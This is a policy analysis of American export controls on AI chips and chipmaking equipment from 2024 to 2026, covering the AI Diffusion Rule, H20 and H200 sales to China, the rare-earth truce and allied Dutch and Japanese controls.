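By late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had turned to other chokepoints around the processor, and in December it controlled high-bandwidth memory for the first time. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) used another density measure, the speed at which a memory stack moves data divided by the stack's area. The limit was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded. Chinese companies now needed a licence to buy this memory, even for their own processors. The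 control did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 could still be shipped to China with high-bandwidth memory.

The December rule also extended American control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, and a companion rule added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS also redefined which chips count as advanced. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* interprets this change as an attempt to pre-empt workarounds. It also notes eight new "red flags", warning signs in a transaction that an exporter must look into. BIS also created an exception that let American companies keep supplying some less advanced factories.

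A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to foundries that do not know their real customer. The discovery of a TSMC processor in Huawei's AI chip had exposed this weakness. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now required foundries to presume that any processor made on a 16-nanometre process or better was a restricted AI chip, unless they could show otherwise.

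BIS gave foundries three ways to do so. The designer could be on a BIS-approved list, the foundry could package the chip itself outside China and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company could confirm the count. That limit is well below the H100's 80 billion transistors but leaves room for ordinary phone and computer chips. A foundry can also check the count itself, whereas it has to take a customer's word for the chip's purpose. Of BIS's chip limits, this one came closest to adjusting automatically. BIS expected ordinary chips to gain transistors, so the rule raised the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

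### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious control came out in the same week. BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later, five days before Trump took office. Earlier rules had tried to keep chips from China and from countries that might pass them on. This one set terms for the whole world. Its purpose was partly to stop diversion and partly to decide where companies would build the largest AI data centres. It divided countries into three groups:

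- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain, could buy chips almost freely.
- China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, along with Macau, faced a presumption of denial.
- Every other country had a quota. This group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states.

The standard quota was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally grant licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Each buyer also had an annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, which needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

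If a Polish cloud company had ordered 3,000 H100s in 2025, the order would have come to about 47 million TPP, so the supplier would have needed a licence. The sale would have used 6 percent of Poland's three-year quota. A Polish university that ordered 1,000 would have stayed within its allowance.

Companies wanting to build on a larger scale could apply for a special authorisation. A trusted company in a quota country could eventually have imported the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s if it met strict security standards. American cloud companies could have built abroad without a licence for each shipment, provided they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one quota country. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, if training had taken more than 10²⁶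 operations. It exempted models whose developers published the weights.

The rule took effect in January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Four months was unusually long, since the chip controls of October 2022 had applied within two weeks. The delay gave companies time to prepare and to lobby a new president before they had to comply.

Nvidia objected before the rule appeared and urged Biden not to limit Trump's options. Foreign governments also objected, and the European Commission complained that BIS had put some EU members in the favoured group and others under quotas, although they share a single market. Critics also warned that countries under quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. That argument was weaker in the short run, because Huawei was struggling to make enough AI chips for customers in China. Defenders had good reason to look beyond China's borders,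 since chips were already reaching Chinese users through third countries. But the quotas were a blunt response, covering about 120 countries when the problem was concentrated in far fewer.

BIS dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. According to O'Melveny (2025), BIS cited concerns that the rule was holding back innovation and hampering diplomacy with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. The same day, BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025).

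No replacement followed for eighteen months, and the abandoned Diffusion Rule stayed in the published regulations. Parts of it had restated older BIS guidance, and companies could not tell whether those parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in a new rule on remote access. The rescinded parts include the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the small-order allowance and the special data-centre authorisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception that helps manufacturers.

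Part of the Diffusion Rule has returned in narrower form, and the resemblance gives Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) its title. The new rule requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had quotas under the Diffusion Rule. It also requires a licence when a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit low and notes that the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was more than twice as large. However, that allowance applied to a buyer's own chips, while the new limit applies to computing power that Chinese companies rent. The administration had called Biden's rule too burdensome, but it now expects exporters to know who their customers' customers are.

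The Diffusion Rule thus took legal force and stayed on the books for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

### Do American institutions favour export controls?

Bradford and colleagues offer an explanation for why the United States governs chips mainly in this way. They observe that the United States, China and the European Union all use export controls, subsidies and investment screening, but in different proportions. Most accounts attribute the differences to the threats each government faces and the power it holds. Bradford and colleagues accept that explanation and add a domestic one.

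Congress has given the US president wide powers over exports, so he can tighten controls alone. Only Congress can fund subsidies, and its members attach unrelated demands to the money or steer it towards their own districts. Because of the country's free-market tradition, federal departments also have little experience of directing an industry. Bradford and colleagues therefore expect the United States to keep preferring export controls to large-scale industrial policy. They also expect weak agencies and corporate lobbying to restrain both policies, which makes them cautiously optimistic that the technology conflict will not escalate without limit.

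From 2022 to 2025, BIS used its delegated power to restrict chips, then chips redesigned to comply with the first rules, then memory and foundries. It did this without a vote in Congress, which the chip subsidies required.

The claim that changes of party make subsidies hard to maintain has held up less well. Most CHIPS Act grants survived Trump's hostility in some form, whereas his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule with an announcement. The comparison is imperfect because the Diffusion Rule burdened friendly countries and had no established beneficiaries, and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 outlasted Biden's presidency. Still, subsidies have recipients who will defend them, whereas export controls mostly give companies a reason to want them removed.

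The CHIPS Act also weakens the claim about free markets. The US government became a shareholder in Intel a few months after Bradford and colleagues wrote that it spreads its support in ways that encourage competition and avoids backing national champions.

Lobbying had a mixed effect. Nvidia held about 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls, so it had a strong reason to oppose them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said publicly that there was no substitute for the Chinese market. BIS still tightened the rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The industry's clearest victory was over the Diffusion Rule, but it is hard to credit domestic lobbying alone, because foreign governments also disliked the rule and a new president had no stake in it.

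The evidence that agencies are weak is stronger. BIS announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS still had the legal power to make the rule but had evidently lost control of writing it.

A simpler rival explanation, which the American record alone cannot rule out, is that the United States relies on export controls because it has chokepoints in chip design and chipmaking equipment. China lacks such chokepoints in chips and has relied on subsidies there, but it restricts exports of the minerals that chipmakers need, where it does have chokepoints. On this view, a country uses whichever tool its position in the supply chain makes effective, and domestic institutions matter more for how quickly a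 government can act and how easily it can change its policy.

### What one rule makes, another can unmake

BIS can loosen its controls as freely as it tightens them. In May 2025 it disabled the Diffusion Rule without issuing a new rule, by instructing its enforcement staff not to enforce it. It can also keep a control in place but approve more licences under it, which outsiders may not notice because licensing decisions are mostly confidential.

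Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards stricter controls since 2022 despite the reversals, and much of the structure has lasted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), and the November 2026 rule uses the same measure. But the policy has changed even though the measure hasn't. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips sold to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Those chips included Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H800 that BIS had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in 2023, but has faster links and more memory than the H800.

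## 2025 and 2026: chip controls become part of trade bargaining

The January 2026 rule on the H200 followed nine months of reversals that began with a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. Khawam notes that American officials had long said national security export controls were not negotiable. Trump had broken that principle for one company in 2018, when he reversed course on ZTE. From 2025 his administration bargained over the chip controls, and China could offer to ease its own controls in return.

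### The H20, banned and sold again

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Five days later officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. They said it addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025).

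Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, about a tenth of its revenue. Because of the new requirement, it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchases it had already committed to (NVIDIA, 2025).

The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would allow sales again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to talks with China over rare-earth magnets. In August the administration required that the government receive 15 percent of the revenue in exchange for allowing the sales. If quarterly sales had returned to their level just before the ban, the government's share would have been about $700 million a quarter.

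The 15 percent payment never became a rule. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). In a filing quoted by Capital Brief (2025), Nvidia warned that any such request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, nevertheless presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

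The Chinese government then discouraged its own companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for access to better chips. Within five months the US administration had offered a much better chip, though it is hard to say how much the pressure influenced that decision.

### Rare earths and the subsidiaries rule

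Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong permanent magnets, among other things. China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Its refining share is about the same as TSMC's share of advanced contract chipmaking in 2020, so rare earths give China a chokepoint comparable to those the United States and its allies hold in chips.

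In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's expanded chip controls that month. In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths.

The next American move was a change to the Entity List. The list had covered only the organisations named on it, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. For example, if one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip-packaging plant in Suzhou and another owns 25 percent, their stakes add up to 55 percent, so under the rule the plant faces the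 same restrictions as its owners. The rule also reached Chinese-owned companies outside China, such as the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

In October China widened its rare-earth controls and added new ones on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Some of these measures covered goods that foreign companies made outside China with Chinese materials, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made outside the United States with American tools.

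Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. BIS removed the rule's provisions for a year, after which they would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again (Federal Register, 2025).

BIS estimated that the suspension would spare exporters only 245 licence applications over the year. The rule's effect would probably have been larger than that figure suggests, because many suppliers would have dropped doubtful customers rather than apply for a licence. Still, the United States apparently gave up a modest control in return for relief from a severe one, since few American manufacturers could have replaced Chinese rare earths quickly. The longer-term harm to the United States is that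 China learned it could get a new American export control suspended within weeks by threatening a shortage.

### The H200 for 25 percent

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The previous policy had been to refuse licences for the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20.

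BIS put the new policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP limit is more than four times the level at which BIS began controlling chips in 2022. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which stops Nvidia from designing a new product to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

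The exporter must then certify several things, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in the rule:

- Supply in the United States is sufficient, and sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
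- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, or a sample of it, to confirm what the chips can do.

Officials have discretion to reject an application that meets every condition. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

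Only chips exported from the United States qualify for the easier review, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States before sending them to China. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25 percent tariff on them when they arrive. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and public agencies, so the tariff applies almost only to chips passing through the country. The proclamation also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Nvidia would thus pay $2.5 million on a shipment valued at $10 million, whether or not China let the chips in.

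The volume cap is less strict than it looks. Khawam calculates that it would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. But the cap depends on American sales of the same model, so it will largely stop growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

### Licences without deliveries

Outsiders rarely learn what BIS approves, but ECRA lets the chairs of certain committees disclose licensing information. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the applications that Nvidia, AMD and others had made since December. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers by May, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about a quarter, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

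| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not named as such |
| DiDi | 99,780 | Not named as such |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |

The four companies on the Pentagon's list account for about 31 percent of the total. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that proportion "astonishing" and asked whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department answered that the January rule adds significant security requirements. Both could be right, since the rule does not disqualify a buyer simply for being on the Pentagon's list. In about five months, officials also approved a volume very close to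 Khawam's estimate of what the cap would allow.

None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of the total revenue it had forecast. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped these shipments. Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

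The slow start was due in large part to China's government. After Trump's December announcement, it held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips. By November, several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission yet to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reports cited by Financial Express.

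The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each H200 would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have recorded most of the revenue in another quarter, or the count may be wrong. There is better evidence that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than their government let in.

### The truce after its first year

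The Busan truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, and that month the two governments agreed to extend the truce, but only to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The formal notices followed a few days before the November deadline.

| Measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|
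| American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and other goods | 10 January 2027 |
| China's 24 percent tariff on American goods (a 10 percent tariff still applies) | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 January 2027 |

The United States also held off on penalties against China's shipping industry and extended 178 exemptions from its tariffs on Chinese goods.

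BIS gave no substantive reason for its extension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes it as what the United States gave in exchange for rare-earth relief, and notes that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice. Exporters therefore have to keep checking who owns their customers, in case the rule returns in January. China's concession is also provisional. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said that China had temporarily lifted the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States but kept its general licensing system and a ban on sales to the American military.

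Neither government was satisfied with what the other had delivered. Days before the deadline, Bessent urged China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, named farm purchases and rare earths among those commitments. A former senior American official told The National that some people in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

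Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies, and were due to meet in Miami in December, for the fourth time that year. The meetings kept the truce in place but produced no lasting settlement on chips or minerals. A few days after the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners it accused of having too much manufacturing capacity, with a 20 percent rate for China.

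American chip policy kept changing during the truce. BIS issued its rule on rented computing power in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and added seven more Asian companies to the Entity List the following week. The administration was willing to tighten rules against evasion while it negotiated, provided it left the specific measures in the truce alone. This gives some support to the White House's claim, reported in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), that it runs the strictest export control system in modern history. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said at the time of the Washington visit that Trump was the first president to negotiate such controls away. His complaint is accurate for the subsidiaries rule, though the United States got something of value in return.

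### Sell or deny

Supporters and opponents of selling chips like the H200 to China mostly share the aim of keeping American AI ahead, but they disagree about what the sales would do.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI when it approved the H200, was the best-known advocate of selling. The argument has three premises:

1. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will buy from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, and those companies will use the money and experience to catch up.
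2. If Chinese developers build their systems on American chips, they will go on needing them, and the United States will keep its leverage.
3. Sales in China bring in billions of dollars that American chipmakers can spend on research, and the Treasury collects a quarter of the value.

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and McGuire are among those who would deny the chips. Their argument also has three premises:

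1. China's main obstacle in AI is a shortage of computing power.
2. Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips to end that shortage, so imported chips would add to China's supply instead of displacing Chinese ones.
3. No licence condition can keep the chips away from China's military once they are in the country.

The first premise on each side depends on how many chips China can make. Khawam's comparison implies that all Chinese factories, including those working for Huawei, would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. Chinese buyers sought 3.4 million American chips in about five months. Those requests surely overstate real demand, because buyers who expect officials to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more. But even if they wanted only a third of what they asked for, their demand would be more than twice China's 2026 output.

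When Chinese chips are this scarce, an American export ban does little to increase Huawei's sales, because its factories limit how much it can sell. A ban might still help Huawei by letting it charge more or by persuading Beijing to spend more on its factories. The argument for selling American chips to China will become stronger if Chinese factories expand enough to compete for customers. In 2026, however, the Chinese government was already restricting imports to reserve part of the market for domestic chips, so Huawei had much of the protection that American sales were supposed to take away.

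That policy also weakens the premise about dependence. American chips can make Chinese developers dependent only if they buy many of them, and Beijing decided how many they could buy. Beijing had good reason to be wary, since Washington had cut off the H20 overnight in April 2025. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better" and that China would keep developing its own. Even Sacks said in December, within days of Trump's announcement, that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

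The premise about research money looks weakest. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia made an adjusted profit of $54 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $8.2 billion. It also forecast further growth for the following quarter while assuming no data-centre computing sales in China. Nvidia is therefore not short of money for research. Losing the Chinese market could still hurt it in the long run if a Chinese rival grew large there and then competed abroad, but that argument repeats the first premise.

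Supporters of denying China chips can cite Chinese researchers as part of their evidence that computing power is China's main constraint. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years at no more than 20 percent, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. Another Chinese scientist said the gap with the United States might be widening. Researchers who want their governments and employers to get them more chips have an interest in emphasizing the shortage, and DeepSeek's models show that good work is possible despite it. But the applications for 3.4 million chips support the researchers' claim, because companies were trying to spend heavily to relieve the shortage.

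Beijing's conduct is harder to fit with this premise. A government that saw computing power as the main obstacle would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong. McGuire argued early in the year that its refusal to admit the chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, likewise thought Beijing was trying to build up domestic chips while getting the best foreign ones available. Those explanations had become less convincing by November, when most of the chips had still not been admitted. It seems more likely that the government is willing to accept slower progress in AI now in return for independence later, while its companies are not. In that case the shortage is real but influences Chinese policy less than supporters of denial expect.

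The figures are fairly consistent with the second premise for denial. If China had received all 879,868 approved chips on top of its own output, it would have had nearly three times as many new advanced chips in 2026 as from its own output alone. Khawam judges that the volume the cap allows would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones.

History supports the third premise, since American officials struggled two decades earlier to check on supercomputers already sold to China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the January rule's certifications face "significant verification challenges", because a buyer can move chips after they arrive and the most likely buyers have documented links to the military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said when it announced the rule that controlled sales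 would strengthen American technology, and Kessler said that export controls should change as technology does. These are arguments for selling the chips, but they do not explain how BIS would find out if a buyer broke its promises.

The 2026 figures therefore support the advocates of denying China chips on scarcity, and the critics in Beijing of dependence on American chips on leverage. They can't show whether denial speeds up China's chip industry over a decade, because China restricted its own purchases the whole time the United States was willing to sell. The January policy also gave Beijing a new choice. It could hold the chips at the border while its own industry grew, and let them in if its AI companies fell too far behind. The United States could withdraw the licences, but that would probably cause a dispute over the truce.

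### Can the government charge for a licence?

ECRA forbids officials to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application. The 15 percent arrangement on the H20 appeared to conflict with that ban, and the administration never published a legal basis for it. A payment that a company makes to obtain permission is hard to distinguish from a fee, though defenders of the arrangement could say that Nvidia would be paying voluntarily.

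The second difficulty is the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of matching the services that exporters used. A charge set as a percentage of revenue has the same flaw. Nvidia might have been able to avoid this problem by shipping H20s straight from Asia to China, since it is unclear whether a chip that never enters the United States counts as exported from one of its states.

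The 25 percent tariff on the H200 formally avoids both problems. It is a duty on imports, which the president can impose under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 if the commerce secretary finds that the imports threaten national security. Lutnick sent Trump such a finding on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25 percent fee.

A court that looked at how the scheme works might still treat it as a tax on exports. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States". The January rule requires exporters to bring the chips into the country, the tariff applies because the chips will then leave, and the proclamation denies the usual refund. The national security finding also fits the tariff poorly. The secretary was concerned that the United States depends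 on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts most of the chips it depends on. The government could reply that section 232 allows a broad plan of action, and that it is sensible to exempt useful imports and tax the rest.

Nobody has an obvious reason to bring the case. Nvidia could sue to recover the duty, but it wants the licences, and the officials it would be suing decide on its applications. A competitor or an opponent of chip sales would have trouble showing that the tariff harmed it. An unlawful charge could therefore remain in place for years because the company that pays it would rather pay than lose the market.

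Importers were more willing to challenge Trump's much broader tariffs, which he imposed under IEEPA on goods from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the majority held that this does not include the power to tax them. The ruling did not affect the chip tariff, which rests on section 232, or export controls, which rest on ECRA. Presidents can also still use IEEPA to block transactions, as the original order on investment in China did.

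The ruling changed what Trump could threaten in talks with China. Under IEEPA he had raised tariffs within days by declaring an emergency, but section 232 and the main law on unfair trade practices both require an investigation first. BIS can tighten or suspend an export control with a single notice. After February 2026, export controls were therefore among the quickest measures a president could offer or threaten. This made them more useful for bargaining and gave China more reason to ask for their removal.

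## Allied coordination, 2019 to 2026

The United States can decide alone whether Nvidia may sell a chip to China. It has much less power over the machines that make chips, because no American company builds advanced lithography machines. ASML leads that market, and Nikon and Canon of Japan make less advanced models. American companies do make deposition and etching machines, but they compete with Tokyo Electron, which can take the customers they have to turn away. Steinfeld recounts that after BIS issued its October 2022 rule, American suppliers stopped installing equipment in Chinese factories and withdrew their workers within days. Dutch and Japanese law did not require suppliers to do the same.

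Following the American example would have been expensive for the allies. Chinese customers accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024 (Hindustan Times, *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*). China's share of ASML's total revenue, which includes maintenance, was 29.1 percent in 2025, or about €9.5 billion. The company expects that share to be about 20 percent in 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Tokyo Electron depends on China even more, for over 40 percent of its revenue in the year to March 2025.

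### From one licence to three sets of rules

The first important allied control concerned a single EUV machine that the Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship to a Chinese chipmaker. The machine contained too little American technology for American law to cover it, so Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019 and ASML never shipped the machine. This account comes from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. The Netherlands has barred EUV sales to China ever since.

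That left the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of them, called immersion machines, project light through a film of water to print finer patterns. They still cannot print the smallest features in one exposure, so Chinese factories expose the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC made Huawei's 7-nanometre phone processor this way. The method is slow, and industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times estimate that about 40 percent of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80.

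After October 2022 the Biden administration asked both allies to restrict these machines too. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but did not publish it. The two allies then wrote their own rules.

| In force | Government | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | Exporters need a licence for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Exporters need a licence for the better DUV immersion machines and some deposition equipment |
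| November 2023 | United States | BIS claims control over two older ASML immersion models bound for advanced Chinese plants |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The Dutch government takes over licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | BIS extends its control to much more foreign-made equipment but exempts countries it trusts to run comparable controls |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Exporters need a licence for some measuring and inspection equipment |

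BIS used the foreign direct product rule and related provisions in both American steps. The November 2023 step was awkward for the Dutch because BIS was now licensing Dutch machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to control. Within a year, the Netherlands put those models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under its own rules, and BIS stopped licensing them.

The December 2024 rule made this exchange available to allies generally. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Companies in the exempt countries answered to their own governments. An ally could therefore avoid American control over its companies' exports by running export controls that Washington found adequate.

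The controls took effect slowly enough for Chinese companies to prepare. The Dutch government let ASML ship some of the restricted machines until the end of 2023, and buyers could still order older models freely. By one estimate, China now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The 2023 rules kept the best machines out of China, but its chipmakers could still use a much larger number of slightly worse ones instead.

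### Engineers in the clean room

A lithography machine also needs constant maintenance, and exposing each layer several times puts more strain on it. According to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*, small errors accumulate until the circuit lines drift out of place, so engineers have to inspect the machines and replace parts regularly. The article estimates that China can build about five DUV machines a year. At that rate, replacing the 343 that China had bought from ASML by early 2026 would take almost seventy years.

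Neither ally banned maintenance. ASML needs Dutch permission to supply parts and software for some restricted machines, but its engineers have kept working in Chinese factories, including some that American engineers had to leave. Ending this work would hurt China sooner than a ban on new machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's help. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a complete ban on servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent.

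### Rules made by ministers

None of the allied controls needed a new statute. Japan's trade ministry amended an ordinance under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The amended ordinance requires a licence for every destination, with an easier process for 42 friendly ones, and does not name China. The Dutch trade minister told parliament of her plans by letter in March 2023 and issued a ministerial regulation at the end of June.

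Japan and the Netherlands control exports under delegated authority, as BIS does under ECRA, but with more checks. Japan invited comments before its rule took effect, whereas BIS usually invites them afterwards. A Dutch company can challenge a refused licence in court, and parliament can dismiss the minister. The American rule of October 2022 applied within days of publication, while the allied rules took effect six and seven months after the January 2023 understanding, which gave Chinese buyers time to place orders. But the Dutch controls have stayed in place through two changes of prime minister, and the first new government widened them.

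The European Union has little say in these decisions. Its 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common list of controlled goods, but national authorities grant or refuse the licences. Article 9 allows a member state to control additional goods for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023. Other members can choose to apply the Dutch list to their own exporters. The treaties leave national security to each member, so the European Commission could not have ordered or forbidden the Dutch controls.

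This arrangement suits governments that want to keep control of their security policy, but it leaves small countries to negotiate with Washington and Beijing largely alone. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining power, and that the United States regards a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

### Controls without Wassenaar

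The allies would normally have taken their proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control lists most members copy into national law. Any of its 42 members can block a change, and Russia is one of them. Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has had strong reason to block new controls that its opponents want, and the members have agreed on little beyond minor updates.

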